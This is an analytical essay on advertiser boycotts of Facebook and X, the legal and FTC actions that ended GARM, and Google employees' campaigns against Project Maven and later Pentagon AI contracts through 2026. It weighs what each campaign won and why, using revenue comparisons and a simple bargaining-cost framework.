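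In September 2020, GARM published a common "brand safety floor", which defined content that should never carry advertising. Above the floor, it sorted sensitive material by risk, and each advertiser could choose how much risk to accept. The categories included hate speech alongside drugs, piracy, weapons and terrorism. The framework mainly protected advertisers from embarrassing placements, whereas Stop Hate for Profit wanted to protect the people targeted by hateful posts. Hill found that the campaign's opposition to racism did not appear in GARM's governing documents.

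Facebook's head of marketing mentioned GARM in messages to advertisers during the boycott, and the company cited it again on 30 July in a point-by-point reply to the campaign. Hill describes this as using the alliance as a shield. Facebook could present itself as meeting the industry's standards for responsible moderation without accepting the civil rights groups' demands. Advertisers who wanted to return could give the same explanation to their staff and customers. Hill's documents show that Facebook made this argument, but not how many advertisers it persuaded.

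### Why YouTube's advertisers got more

Google had announced new rules within four days of the British government's departure from YouTube. The two boycotts differed in at least six ways that could explain the contrast:

| Factor | YouTube, 2017 | Facebook, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Advertisers wanted to protect their own brands | Civil rights groups recruited advertisers to a cause |
| Specificity | Keep advertisements away from extremist videos | Nine demands about moderation and accountability |
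| Checking compliance | Advertisers could examine reports on where their advertisements ran | Facebook largely measured its own performance |
| Time limit | None, and AT&T would stay away until Google fixed the problem | One month, announced in advance |
| Concentration of spending | Five of the top 20 US advertisers froze their spending with Google | The top 100 supplied less than 20% of revenue |
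| Political speech | Little conflict, since most of the videos at issue were extremist propaganda | Direct conflict over posts by a sitting president |

Lost revenue probably does not explain much of the difference between the two outcomes. RBC estimated that Google might lose 1.7 percent of its revenue in 2017, which is within the range estimated above for Facebook. Both companies could have absorbed the loss and waited. The consequences of conceding differed more. Google could expect to earn back part of the cost of its new controls. Stricter moderation of politicians would have brought Facebook into conflict with Trump and his supporters a few months before an election, and might not have led advertisers to pay more.

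Still, we can't tell from two cases which part of the demand mattered most. Advertisers protecting their brands naturally make specific requests that they can check, so the 2017 boycott combined a brand-safety motive with a specific, checkable demand, and in 2020 all three were missing or weaker. The 2020 boycott also involved more political conflict, which could help explain why it won less. To separate these factors, we would need a boycott with a specific, checkable demand about political speech, or one with vague demands about the advertisers' own brands. The companies and the years also differed. Facebook had the pandemic's boom in online sales to replace lost revenue, and GARM did not exist in 2017.

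Facebook's labels show that it could make at least a small concession on political speech. The effect of the time limit is harder to judge. Clorox and the other holdouts kept their ads off Facebook well past July, and Clorox praised the company's progress on hate speech that autumn, but the holdouts were too few to show what an open-ended boycott by all 1,100 participants would have achieved.

Twitter's later history suggests that even a very large loss of advertising may not be enough to win concessions. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, later renamed it X, relaxed its moderation and restored suspended accounts. Advertising revenue fell from about $4.5 billion in 2022 to $2.2 billion in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk's advertising boycott lawsuit against X's former sponsors*. It had recovered only to about $2.9 billion by 2025. Musk responded to the losses by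 publicly swearing at the departing advertisers and then suing some of them. He was a "recalcitrant" target in Baron and Diermeier's sense.

### The lawsuits against advertisers

Joint action by advertisers has become riskier in the United States since 2020. In March 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, said GARM and the World Federation of Advertisers might have broken antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. X sued both in August 2024, along with companies such as Mars and CVS Health, alleging they had conspired to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. GARM closed that month, long before any judge considered whether it had done anything illegal. The federation said the lawsuit had drained its resources.

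Hill notes that GARM did not require its members to advertise less on X. Researchers had instead criticised the alliance's cautious standards for encouraging platforms to restrict lawful material, including news and posts about sexuality.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case on 26 March 2026, as Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) reports. In a passage quoted by Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that represented Tyson Foods in the case, Boyle wrote that the only harm X had described was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", and that antitrust law does not protect a company from this. On this reasoning X would lose even if the advertisers had coordinated. The Next Web took the ruling to mean that they had acted independently, but Boyle does not say so in the quoted passage. The same federal district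 court also dismissed a similar lawsuit by the video platform Rumble, partly because Rumble had sued in the wrong place, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

Despite the advertisers' victory, the World Federation of Advertisers settled with X in July 2026 and said it would not revive GARM or create a similar programme, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026).

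MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reports that X has asked an appeals court to restore its claims against ten advertisers and that the Justice Department supports the request. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others have asked the court to uphold the dismissal. They argue that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

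### The FTC's orders against advertising agencies

The FTC has had more success than X because it targeted the agencies that buy advertising for many companies at once. In June 2025 it approved Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged agency not coordinate to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. Axios' *FTC approves Omnicom, IPG merger* (2025) called such an order rare.

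The final version of the order, in September, barred Omnicom from denying advertising to publishers because of their political or ideological views unless a client expressly and individually told it to. The ban also covered views about the accuracy of news reporting, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*. An agency therefore risks breaking the order if, without a client's instruction, it denies advertising to a site it judges unreliable.

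In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of illegally agreeing on common brand safety standards through GARM and another trade group. The complaint's economic argument was that agencies should compete to offer advertisers the best protection at the lowest price, and that common standards ended this competition. The agencies accepted an order against such agreements but neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. Havas settled on similar terms in June, which gave the FTC orders covering all six of the largest agencies. A federal court approved the 2026 orders, but no judge tested the argument at trial because the agencies settled.

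The FTC was less successful against groups that track misinformation and supply evidence to advertisers. It demanded documents from Media Matters, which had reported that companies' ads were appearing beside antisemitic posts on X. A judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for that report, and in October 2025 an appeals court declined to suspend the judge's order, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. The FTC withdrew this demand and two similar ones in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

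A single company can still stop advertising on a platform for any reason and have its agency carry out the decision. The orders do not bind civil rights groups, so campaigners can still approach advertisers one at a time. But a campaign like Stop Hate for Profit depends on companies leaving together, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that antitrust law forbids "economic boycotts". A cautious corporate lawyer might now advise against joining such a campaign, even though X lost its case.

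### Meta's looser rules in 2025

In January 2025, five months after GARM closed, Meta adopted a more permissive definition of hateful conduct and ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States. Facebook had tightened its rules in 2020 under pressure from civil rights groups and advertisers, and some of those changes lasted less than five years. Hill does not trace what became of each concession, so the 2025 changes are better evidence of Meta's general direction than of what happened to the Holocaust denial ban or the civil rights post.

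Hill sees the new rules as a sign that legal threats were already discouraging efforts against hate speech. The threats may have contributed, since they made another joint boycott less likely, so Meta had less to lose by refusing advertisers' demands. But X had sued advertisers, not Meta, and Trump was about to return to office, which gave Meta a separate reason to relax rules that many Republicans disliked.

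## Google's exit from Project Maven in 2018

Some companies joined the 2020 boycott of Facebook because their staff pressed them to, and Google's employees had put the same kind of pressure on their own company two years earlier. In April 2018, thousands of them signed a letter demanding that Google leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June it promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Maven continued with other suppliers, and by September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using its targeting system.

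### What Google supplied

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, when its 1,100 drones were collecting vast amounts of imagery. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon wanted software to identify objects in the footage and help analysts find targets for air strikes against the Islamic State. Google won its contract that September after a five-month competition among large technology companies. It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, under terms that barred any press release without both companies' consent.

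Google described its part as modest. According to 9to5Google, the company said it was providing open-source object-recognition software already available to its cloud customers, and that the software would only flag images in unclassified data for people to review. Google also insisted that the uses were "non-offensive", Global News reported.

Internal documents show closer involvement. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes a project timeline in which Google staff visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would test the software. Google's engineers kept improving the software with the military's help and were considering harder tasks than detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Both accounts can be true, because software can label a truck without attacking it, and an officer choosing targets may still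 rely on the label.

### From the leak to the announcement

Some people at Google expected trouble from the start. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of the cloud business, warned colleagues by email that the contract would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, on the defence sales team, predicted that the news would get out anyway and suggested that Google release it on its own terms. Google announced nothing, and Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018.

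Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million, but employees continued to object. On 4 April the New York Times published an open letter from employees to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It had more than 3,000 signatures at the time and eventually about 4,000 (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*).

The employees demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and that it write, publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018) reprints both demands.

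The signatories made a business argument as well as a moral one. They warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", as The Washington Times (2018) reported. These two harms correspond to P and E in the formula for R, the cost of refusing. The signatories also argued that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon did not excuse Google's involvement, because Google's motto, "Don't Be Evil", and its billions of users made it different.

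Outside researchers then backed the employees in a second open letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). More than 700 academics had signed it by the start of June, and the total later passed 1,000. The signatories also demanded that Google not put the personal data it collects to military use. About a dozen Google employees resigned.

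On Friday 1 June, Greene told the cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract. Three people who attended said Greene admitted that the backlash had hurt the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Greene also said Google had pursued the deal when it was actively seeking military work. These remarks are the best evidence that the protest caused the exit. In a public post for Google a week later, Greene emphasized the new AI principles more, and said the company had seen the need for them when it first considered the contract.

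### What the employees won

Google granted less than either letter had asked for:

| Demand | Google's response | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel Maven immediately | Finished the contract, which ran to March 2019, and did not renew it | Reversal, delayed |
| Never build warfare technology | Ruled out AI for weapons but kept other military work | Standing rule, narrower than the demand |
| Never use personal data for military purposes | Made no specific promise | Not granted |

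The standing rule was part of the AI Principles that Google published on 7 June. They listed four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
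- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The wording was open to interpretation. In *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, Kelleher (2018) pointed out that Google did not say which weapons have injury as their principal purpose, or whose surveillance norms it meant. The rule may not even have excluded Maven. Google had always maintained that the software only flagged objects for human review, though helping analysts choose targets for air strikes comes close to "directly facilitating" injury.

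Enforcement was also up to Google, which set up internal reviews. No regulator or court could hold it to the principles the way the FTC could hold Facebook to a consent order, and Google could rewrite them at any time.

### How little money was at stake

Google's advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2017 came to about $250 million a day. Advertising supplied most of Alphabet's revenue, so it gives a cautious yardstick for the sums in the leaked emails:

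| Contract | Reported value | Time Google's advertising took to earn as much |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, as Greene described it to staff | $9 million | 52 minutes |
| Maven, Google's share in the emails | $15 million over 18 months | An hour and a half |
| Maven, as the sales team hoped it would grow | $250 million a year | One day |
| JEDI, the Pentagon's planned cloud contract | $10 billion over 10 years | Four days for each year of the contract |

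The $250 million may overstate what Google hoped to earn. Black wrote that "spend is budgeted" at that level, which could refer to the whole programme's budget, although The Intercept interpreted the figure as Google's expected revenue.

JEDI was the larger contract. Black described Maven as "directly related" to an effort to move the Pentagon to the cloud, apparently JEDI, and was delighted that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification. The cost of conceding (C) therefore included a weaker position in a market that Google was just entering. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) reports that Google withdrew from the JEDI bidding in October 2018, but Google might not have won anyway. Winning the whole contract would have added only about 1 percent to its revenue, so the demand to leave Maven was peripheral by any of these measures.

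### Why employees had so much power

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, defines bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side while bearing one's own. AI specialists were well placed to do both. One estimate put their number worldwide as low as 22,400 (another put it at 300,000), and even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. A specialist who resigned could easily find another job, while Google would struggle to replace them.

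If replacing each AI specialist cost Google a year's pay of $400,000, losing 25 of them would have cost $10 million, as much as Maven brought in each year. It is unclear how many of the dozen people who resigned were AI specialists, but Google also had to consider that others might resign or decline to join.

Employees could also organise easily. Belfield lists internal mailing lists and chat rooms among the tools that AI activists used, and notes that they shared a professional culture built around the same few conferences. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that the company responded by closing many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. If Google closed them because of the protest, its managers also thought these forums had helped it.

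Critics could use Google's reputation against it, accusing the company of hypocrisy because its motto had been "Don't be evil." Belfield notes that a consumer business is more exposed to public opinion than a firm like Palantir, which sells data software to large clients. Li had seen this risk too, and urged colleagues to protect the "very positive images" that Google had built around AI.

The employees also had weaknesses, since few belonged to a union and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say even after leaving. But Belfield suggests that Google's management and the Pentagon seem to have assumed a deal needed only their agreement, and had not prepared for employees who could block it.

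### How widely AI researchers shared the objection

A survey gives better evidence of what AI researchers in general thought than the 4,000 signatures do. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. In autumn 2019, 59 percent supported Google's decision to leave Maven, including 38 percent who supported it strongly, and 9 percent opposed it.

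The researchers objected to some kinds of military work more than others. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The share was 20 percent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 percent for military logistics. Google's decision to rule out weapons but continue military work on training and healthcare was therefore close to what many of the people it wanted to hire would accept.

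Thirty-one percent of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. That probably overstates how many would leave. The dozen people who resigned from Google were equal to 0.3 percent of the number who signed the letter, though Maven's software was not an autonomous weapon, and Google gave way before other employees had to decide whether to resign.

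Only 17 percent of the researchers contacted took part in the survey, and those who did were more likely to work in universities than those who did not. Still, 59 percent to 9 percent is a wide margin. The American public might have answered differently, since it trusted the US military about twice as much as researchers working in the United States did. This suggests that Google had more to fear from its staff than from its users.

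### Maven without Google

Google's departure did not stop the project. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote in an email that another technology company would take over the work, according to The Intercept (2019). Walker did not name the company but said it would use Google's ordinary cloud computing service for some of the work. Google had helped the Pentagon with the handover, and its own ethics reviewers had approved the new arrangement. Google thus stopped building Maven's image recognition but could still earn money by renting out computers for the project.

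Maven later grew far beyond the project Google had left. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The system combines data from many sources and helps detect targets. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025.

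The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, as the United States fought Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

These facts support the criticism that the protest only changed which company supplied the weapon. Uber's riders had power over Uber because they could switch to Lyft, which offered nearly the same service. The Pentagon could also turn to other companies, so Google had little power over it. Amazon had competed for the original contract and was already handling some of Maven's computing. One company's refusal can stop such a project only if no competent rival will do the work. Otherwise, it causes at most a delay. Google shortened any delay by staying until March 2019 and helping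 with the transition.

The criticism is weaker if the campaign is judged by what the employees asked for. They wrote that Google should not be in the business of war, and did not demand that the Pentagon abandon Maven. Google's exit satisfied employees who did not want to help build a targeting system. It probably did very little for any who hoped to reduce the number of air strikes, although Maven might have developed faster with Google's engineers.

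### The end of the weapons pledge

Defenders of the protest can also point to its effect on Google's later conduct. Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan writes that the episode made the company wary of any project for the US defence industry. Belfield thought it had at least paused, "and perhaps lastingly complicated", relations between the military and technology firms. Google's pledge against weapons lasted six years and eight months.

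Google's caution faded before it dropped the pledge. A letter from Senator Markey's office to Google about the revised principles cites a November 2021 Wired article headlined "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon". Other companies readily worked on Maven, so it is also hard to find a norm that bound the whole industry. The evidence better supports the claim that the protest restrained Google for several years.

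On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's second inauguration a few weeks earlier. Google's *Responsible AI* justified revising the principles on the grounds that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had since published common standards. Google also cited a global competition for AI leadership, and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with them to support national security.

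The post never mentioned the weapons pledge, and Markey objected to the post's vague language. Only its argument about national security clearly bears on weapons. The 2018 principles had already allowed for technologies with many uses, since Google was to consider the main purpose of each. Google now promised to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. In 2018, it had applied that test to harmful technologies in general but had ruled out weapons separately, without applying the test.

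Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) treated the revision as a retreat from Google's principles. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by technology workers, said the deleted clauses were specific concessions to the Maven protest and accused executives of betraying the workers who won them. The revision removed an obstacle to military contracts, though it did not itself mean that Google was building weapons. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

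## Google staff protests after Maven, from the 2018 walkout to 2026

Google's employees kept protesting after the company left Project Maven, but over the next eight years their protests achieved less and had worse consequences for them. In November 2018, about 20,000 employees walked out over sexual harassment, and Google changed several internal rules. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. In April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Google not to let the Pentagon use its Gemini AI models for classified work. Within hours, Google signed an agreement allowing it.

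### What the walkout won

In October 2018 employees learned that Google's board had approved a $90 million payout to Andy Rubin, a former executive, even though it had found credible a subordinate's claims of sexual misconduct against him. Claire Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, suggested on an internal mailing list for women that they do something about it. According to the Los Angeles Times article *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists*, she and others wrote their demands in a shared document, and the walkout followed within days. Roughly one in five Google employees took part.

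The organisers also made demands on behalf of contract and temporary staff, who made up more than half of the workforce and, as Logic magazine points out, earned less and faced a greater risk of retaliation. Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* sets out how Google answered each demand:

| Demand | Google's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| End forced arbitration for everyone, including contract staff | Ended it for harassment and assault claims, then for all claims by full-time employees | Standing rule, narrower than the demand |
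| Let employees bring a colleague to meetings with human resources | Agreed, but each colleague may do this only twice a year | Procedural change |
| Publish a report on harassment cases | Promised an internal report | Procedural change |
| Create a clear, anonymous way to report misconduct | Promised to look into a new process and set up a team for complaints | Procedural change |
| Release data on pay gaps by race, gender and ethnicity | Restated its diversity goals | Not granted |
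| Have the chief diversity officer report to the chief executive | Made no change | Not granted |
| Put an employee representative on the board | Gave no answer | Not granted |

Forced arbitration sends an employee's legal claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court, which can keep the claim out of public view. Google at first lifted it only for sexual harassment and assault. Two employees, Tanuja Gupta and Vicki Tardif, wanted it lifted more broadly and began lobbying Congress with the help of a plaintiffs' lawyers' association. In February 2019, days before Gupta was to present a bill against forced arbitration alongside members of Congress, Google ended the practice for all its full-time employees. Google cannot reverse the exemption for sexual harassment and assault, because a 2022 federal law lets people with such claims go to court even if their contracts require arbitration.

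The walkout did no visible damage to Google's business. Its parent company, Alphabet, set records for quarterly revenue and profit over the following year. It also added more than 18,000 employees in the twelve months to April 2019, so the bad publicity was not deterring many applicants. Google probably gave way on arbitration because the change was cheap and the subject was embarrassing.

### The end of the Chinese search engine

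Employees were also protesting at the time against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that The Intercept had revealed in August 2018. Google had imposed unusual secrecy on the staff developing it, and in an open letter that month, employees complained that they could not make ethical choices without knowing what they were building.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Congress in December 2018 that the company had no plans to launch a search service in China. In July 2019 another executive told a Senate committee that Google had terminated the project. Google had reversed course but did not rule out trying again.

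Human rights groups also opposed Dragonfly, and Mike Pence, then the US vice-president, publicly called on Google to end it. Ending it meant giving up a possible market but no existing revenue, because Google had stopped running a search engine in mainland China in 2010. Refusing the employees' demand would have been riskier than it was over Maven, because the White House was on their side this time, whereas the government was Maven's customer.

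### Tighter rules and the first dismissals

Before the walkout, some employees could bargain with executives in private. Liz Fong-Jones belonged to a group that objected to a rule requiring real names on Google Plus, the company's social network, because the rule could endanger vulnerable users. After long talks, Google dropped it. Fong-Jones told the Los Angeles Times that such talks worked because managers and employees trusted each other not to make their disputes public.

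In August 2019 Google issued guidelines that discouraged political discussion on internal channels. It said employees had asked for clearer rules. Moderators of some large mailing lists asked members to take politics elsewhere, and other moderators deleted posts criticising Google for hiring a former Department of Homeland Security official. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, has described how the company also closed many lists.

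The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, made Google tell its staff that they could still discuss their working conditions. That protection covers complaints about harassment or pay much more clearly than objections to a customer, so the walkout's organisers had a stronger legal position than employees who protested against military contracts. Several of the organisers nevertheless left within a year. Stapleton said Google had demoted her, and Meredith Whittaker, another organiser, said it had told her that her role would change. Google denied retaliating against anyone.

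In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, saying they had broken its data security rules. In 2021 the labour board's acting general counsel found that Google had "arguably violated" the law in dismissing three activists, according to Anway, in *Tech Worker Activism Presents Opportunities for Building Worker Power*. By then, their colleagues had known for well over a year that people who organised could lose their jobs.

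Timnit Gebru's departure in late 2020 caused wider anger. Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical Artificial Intelligence team, says the company fired her for refusing to withdraw a paper on how its language technology could disadvantage marginalised groups. Google said she had resigned. Communications of the ACM reports that two engineers quit in protest.

In January 2021 several hundred employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union. It represented only a fraction of Google's 260,000 employees and contractors, according to the campaign group Accountable Tech. It is a minority union, which workers can join without first winning a majority vote in their workplace. Such a union cannot negotiate a collective agreement (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, *The Future of Tech Labor*, 2025). It could organise and publicise complaints, but Google had no duty to bargain with it.

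### Project Nimbus and the sit-ins of 2024

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google says the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. However, Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that training materials leaked in 2022 showed Israel's defence ministry could use Google's AI tools for face detection and object tracking.

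The contract also forbids the companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular parts of the government. Google could not let Nimbus lapse as it had Maven, and meeting its employees' demand to leave would mean breaking an agreement with a government. The clause therefore raised C, the cost of conceding, before the protests began. The contract's $1.2 billion was minor for Google, which earned that much from advertising in about five days in 2017 and had to share the contract with Amazon.

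On 16 April 2024, protesters from the technology workers' campaign No Tech for Apartheid occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day, and the total reached about 50 within a week. The campaign said some of those dismissed had not taken part, while Google said it had confirmed that all of them were involved in disruptive activity. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to debate politics.

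Google fired about four times as many people as had resigned over Maven. It probably judged that the 50 employees it fired were easier to replace than AI specialists, or that keeping them would encourage more sit-ins.

The dismissed workers complained to the labour board and asked for reinstatement and back pay. They argued that the law protected their protest because it concerned their working conditions. That connection is harder to establish when a protest is about a customer, and occupying an office gave Google a separate reason to dismiss them. The board also could not settle such questions quickly, because for most of 2025 it had too few members to decide cases.

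### What Microsoft cut off in 2025

Microsoft also fired protesters, but it later gave up some of the work they objected to. In April 2025 it fired two employees who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations to protest its contracts with Israel. It fired several more in August, after protesters occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith.

That same month the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, which found evidence for parts of the report. In September Smith announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

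Smith credited the Guardian's reporting. Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so the journalists had shown that a customer was breaking the rules. Enforcing them against one unit was a much smaller concession than ending all military work for Israel, which the protesters wanted and Microsoft refused. The protests may have made the report harder to ignore, but an earlier review, begun after employees and the press raised concerns, had found no evidence that the military was using Microsoft's technology to harm people. Specific evidence seems to have been decisive, as it was when Consumer Reports complained to the FTC about Facebook's facial recognition.

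The concession was a partial reversal and may not have stopped the surveillance. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

### The classified Gemini agreement

Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, builds Gemini. In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for "any lawful purpose". When Anthropic, a rival developer, refused to drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products.

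On Monday 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai in a public letter to reject classified work. Google signed its agreement hours later, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan.

The agreement states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, also concluded that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government uses. Google's terms appeared weaker than those OpenAI had accepted, though OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

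Google said in an internal memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. Spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, told staff that its principles had not changed and that Google still weighed each project's benefits against its harms. He argued that Google must work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

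It is hard to see how Google can weigh the harms of uses it may never learn about. It still turns down some military work, and it reportedly withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. A review can stop such a contract because the bid specifies the use, whereas a general licence for lawful purposes does not.

### Alex Turner's campaign inside DeepMind

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is the most detailed account of the opposition. Alex Turner, then a research scientist there, spent several months trying to prevent the deal. His account is partisan and omits what was said in his most important meeting, but it names people and gives dates, and press reports support parts of it.

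Turner thought petitions and sit-ins would fail, and that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He believed AI teams depended on a few people who were very hard to replace. He also thought that if a large group threatened to resign together, Google could offer its most senior members retention bonuses. Once a few had accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything.

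Turner therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. In March Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

The brief may have delayed Google's agreement. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven, and that the employees' signatures added to their worries. Eight years later, the Maven protest was still making Google look like an unreliable supplier, which could lose it business but also gave executives a reason to show they would not back out again.

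Turner also wrote a 25-page plan for overseeing government contracts. A seven-member review body would advise Pichai and the chief scientist, and Google would have to tell its AI staff each year if executives had overruled the body. To make the plan easier to accept, he gave the cloud business two seats and limited any delay to ten days. He presented the idea to Dean over lunch, but Dean did not take up his proposal to lead the body. Hassabis passed the plan to two senior policy staff, and Turner never received their assessment.

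Outside experts gave less help than in 2018, when more than 1,000 academics backed the Maven letter. Turner approached Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for campaigning against autonomous weapons, at a conference of the association Russell helps lead. Turner says that Russell agreed to seek a statement supporting Anthropic and that the association promised its members a poll on it, but neither the statement nor the poll appeared.

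Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, and infers from its weak terms that he never made that threat. The inference is shaky, because the Pentagon wanted the same broad terms from every supplier, and Turner concedes that it would have rejected his own plan. A threat from Dean might have led Google to refuse the contract, but it could hardly have produced a stricter one, so little can be inferred from the terms about what he did in private.

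### Why Google could refuse its staff

About 4,000 Google employees signed the 2018 letter against Maven, nearly 5 percent of a workforce of roughly 85,000. The 2026 letter had 1,000 signatures by May, about 0.5 percent of a workforce of around 190,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 2026 count came only a week after the letter appeared, but visible opposition was clearly smaller than in 2018.

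Laura Nolan blames layoffs and cost-cutting for weakening employees, and says managers think AI may replace engineers. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune also thought automation had made it harder to push back. Employees who fear dismissal have good reason not to annoy their employer over a military contract, and worries about jobs are widespread. In July 2026 more than 4,500 employees signed a petition for better protection against layoffs, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026).

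The same petition suggests that employees can still organise, since it collected more names than the Maven letter even without the old mailing lists. Secrecy probably hurt the Pentagon protest more than the loss of those lists. Google never clearly told staff that it was negotiating, and the DeepMind researcher said many did not know about the deal or the letter. In 2018 employees had time to build support because they learned about Maven a year before the contract ended, whereas the 2026 letter became public on the day Google signed.

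Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. This lowered R, what Google stood to lose by refusing the employees' demand, because engineers who wanted to avoid military work had fewer employers to move to and critics had less reason to single out Google. But rivals also did military work in 2018, and Google still chose not to renew the Maven contract.

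The threat of government reprisal was new. When Google left Maven, it lost a small contract and perhaps some goodwill at the Pentagon. In 2026, the government had just tried to cut one of Google's competitors off from military contractors, and it was also pursuing antitrust cases against Google. Suppose, using invented figures, that rejecting the Pentagon's terms carried a 5 percent chance of losing $10 billion in business. That risk alone would add $500 million to C, about 50 times what Maven paid Google in a year. Even a small chance of such a penalty would outweigh everything Google had at stake in 2018.

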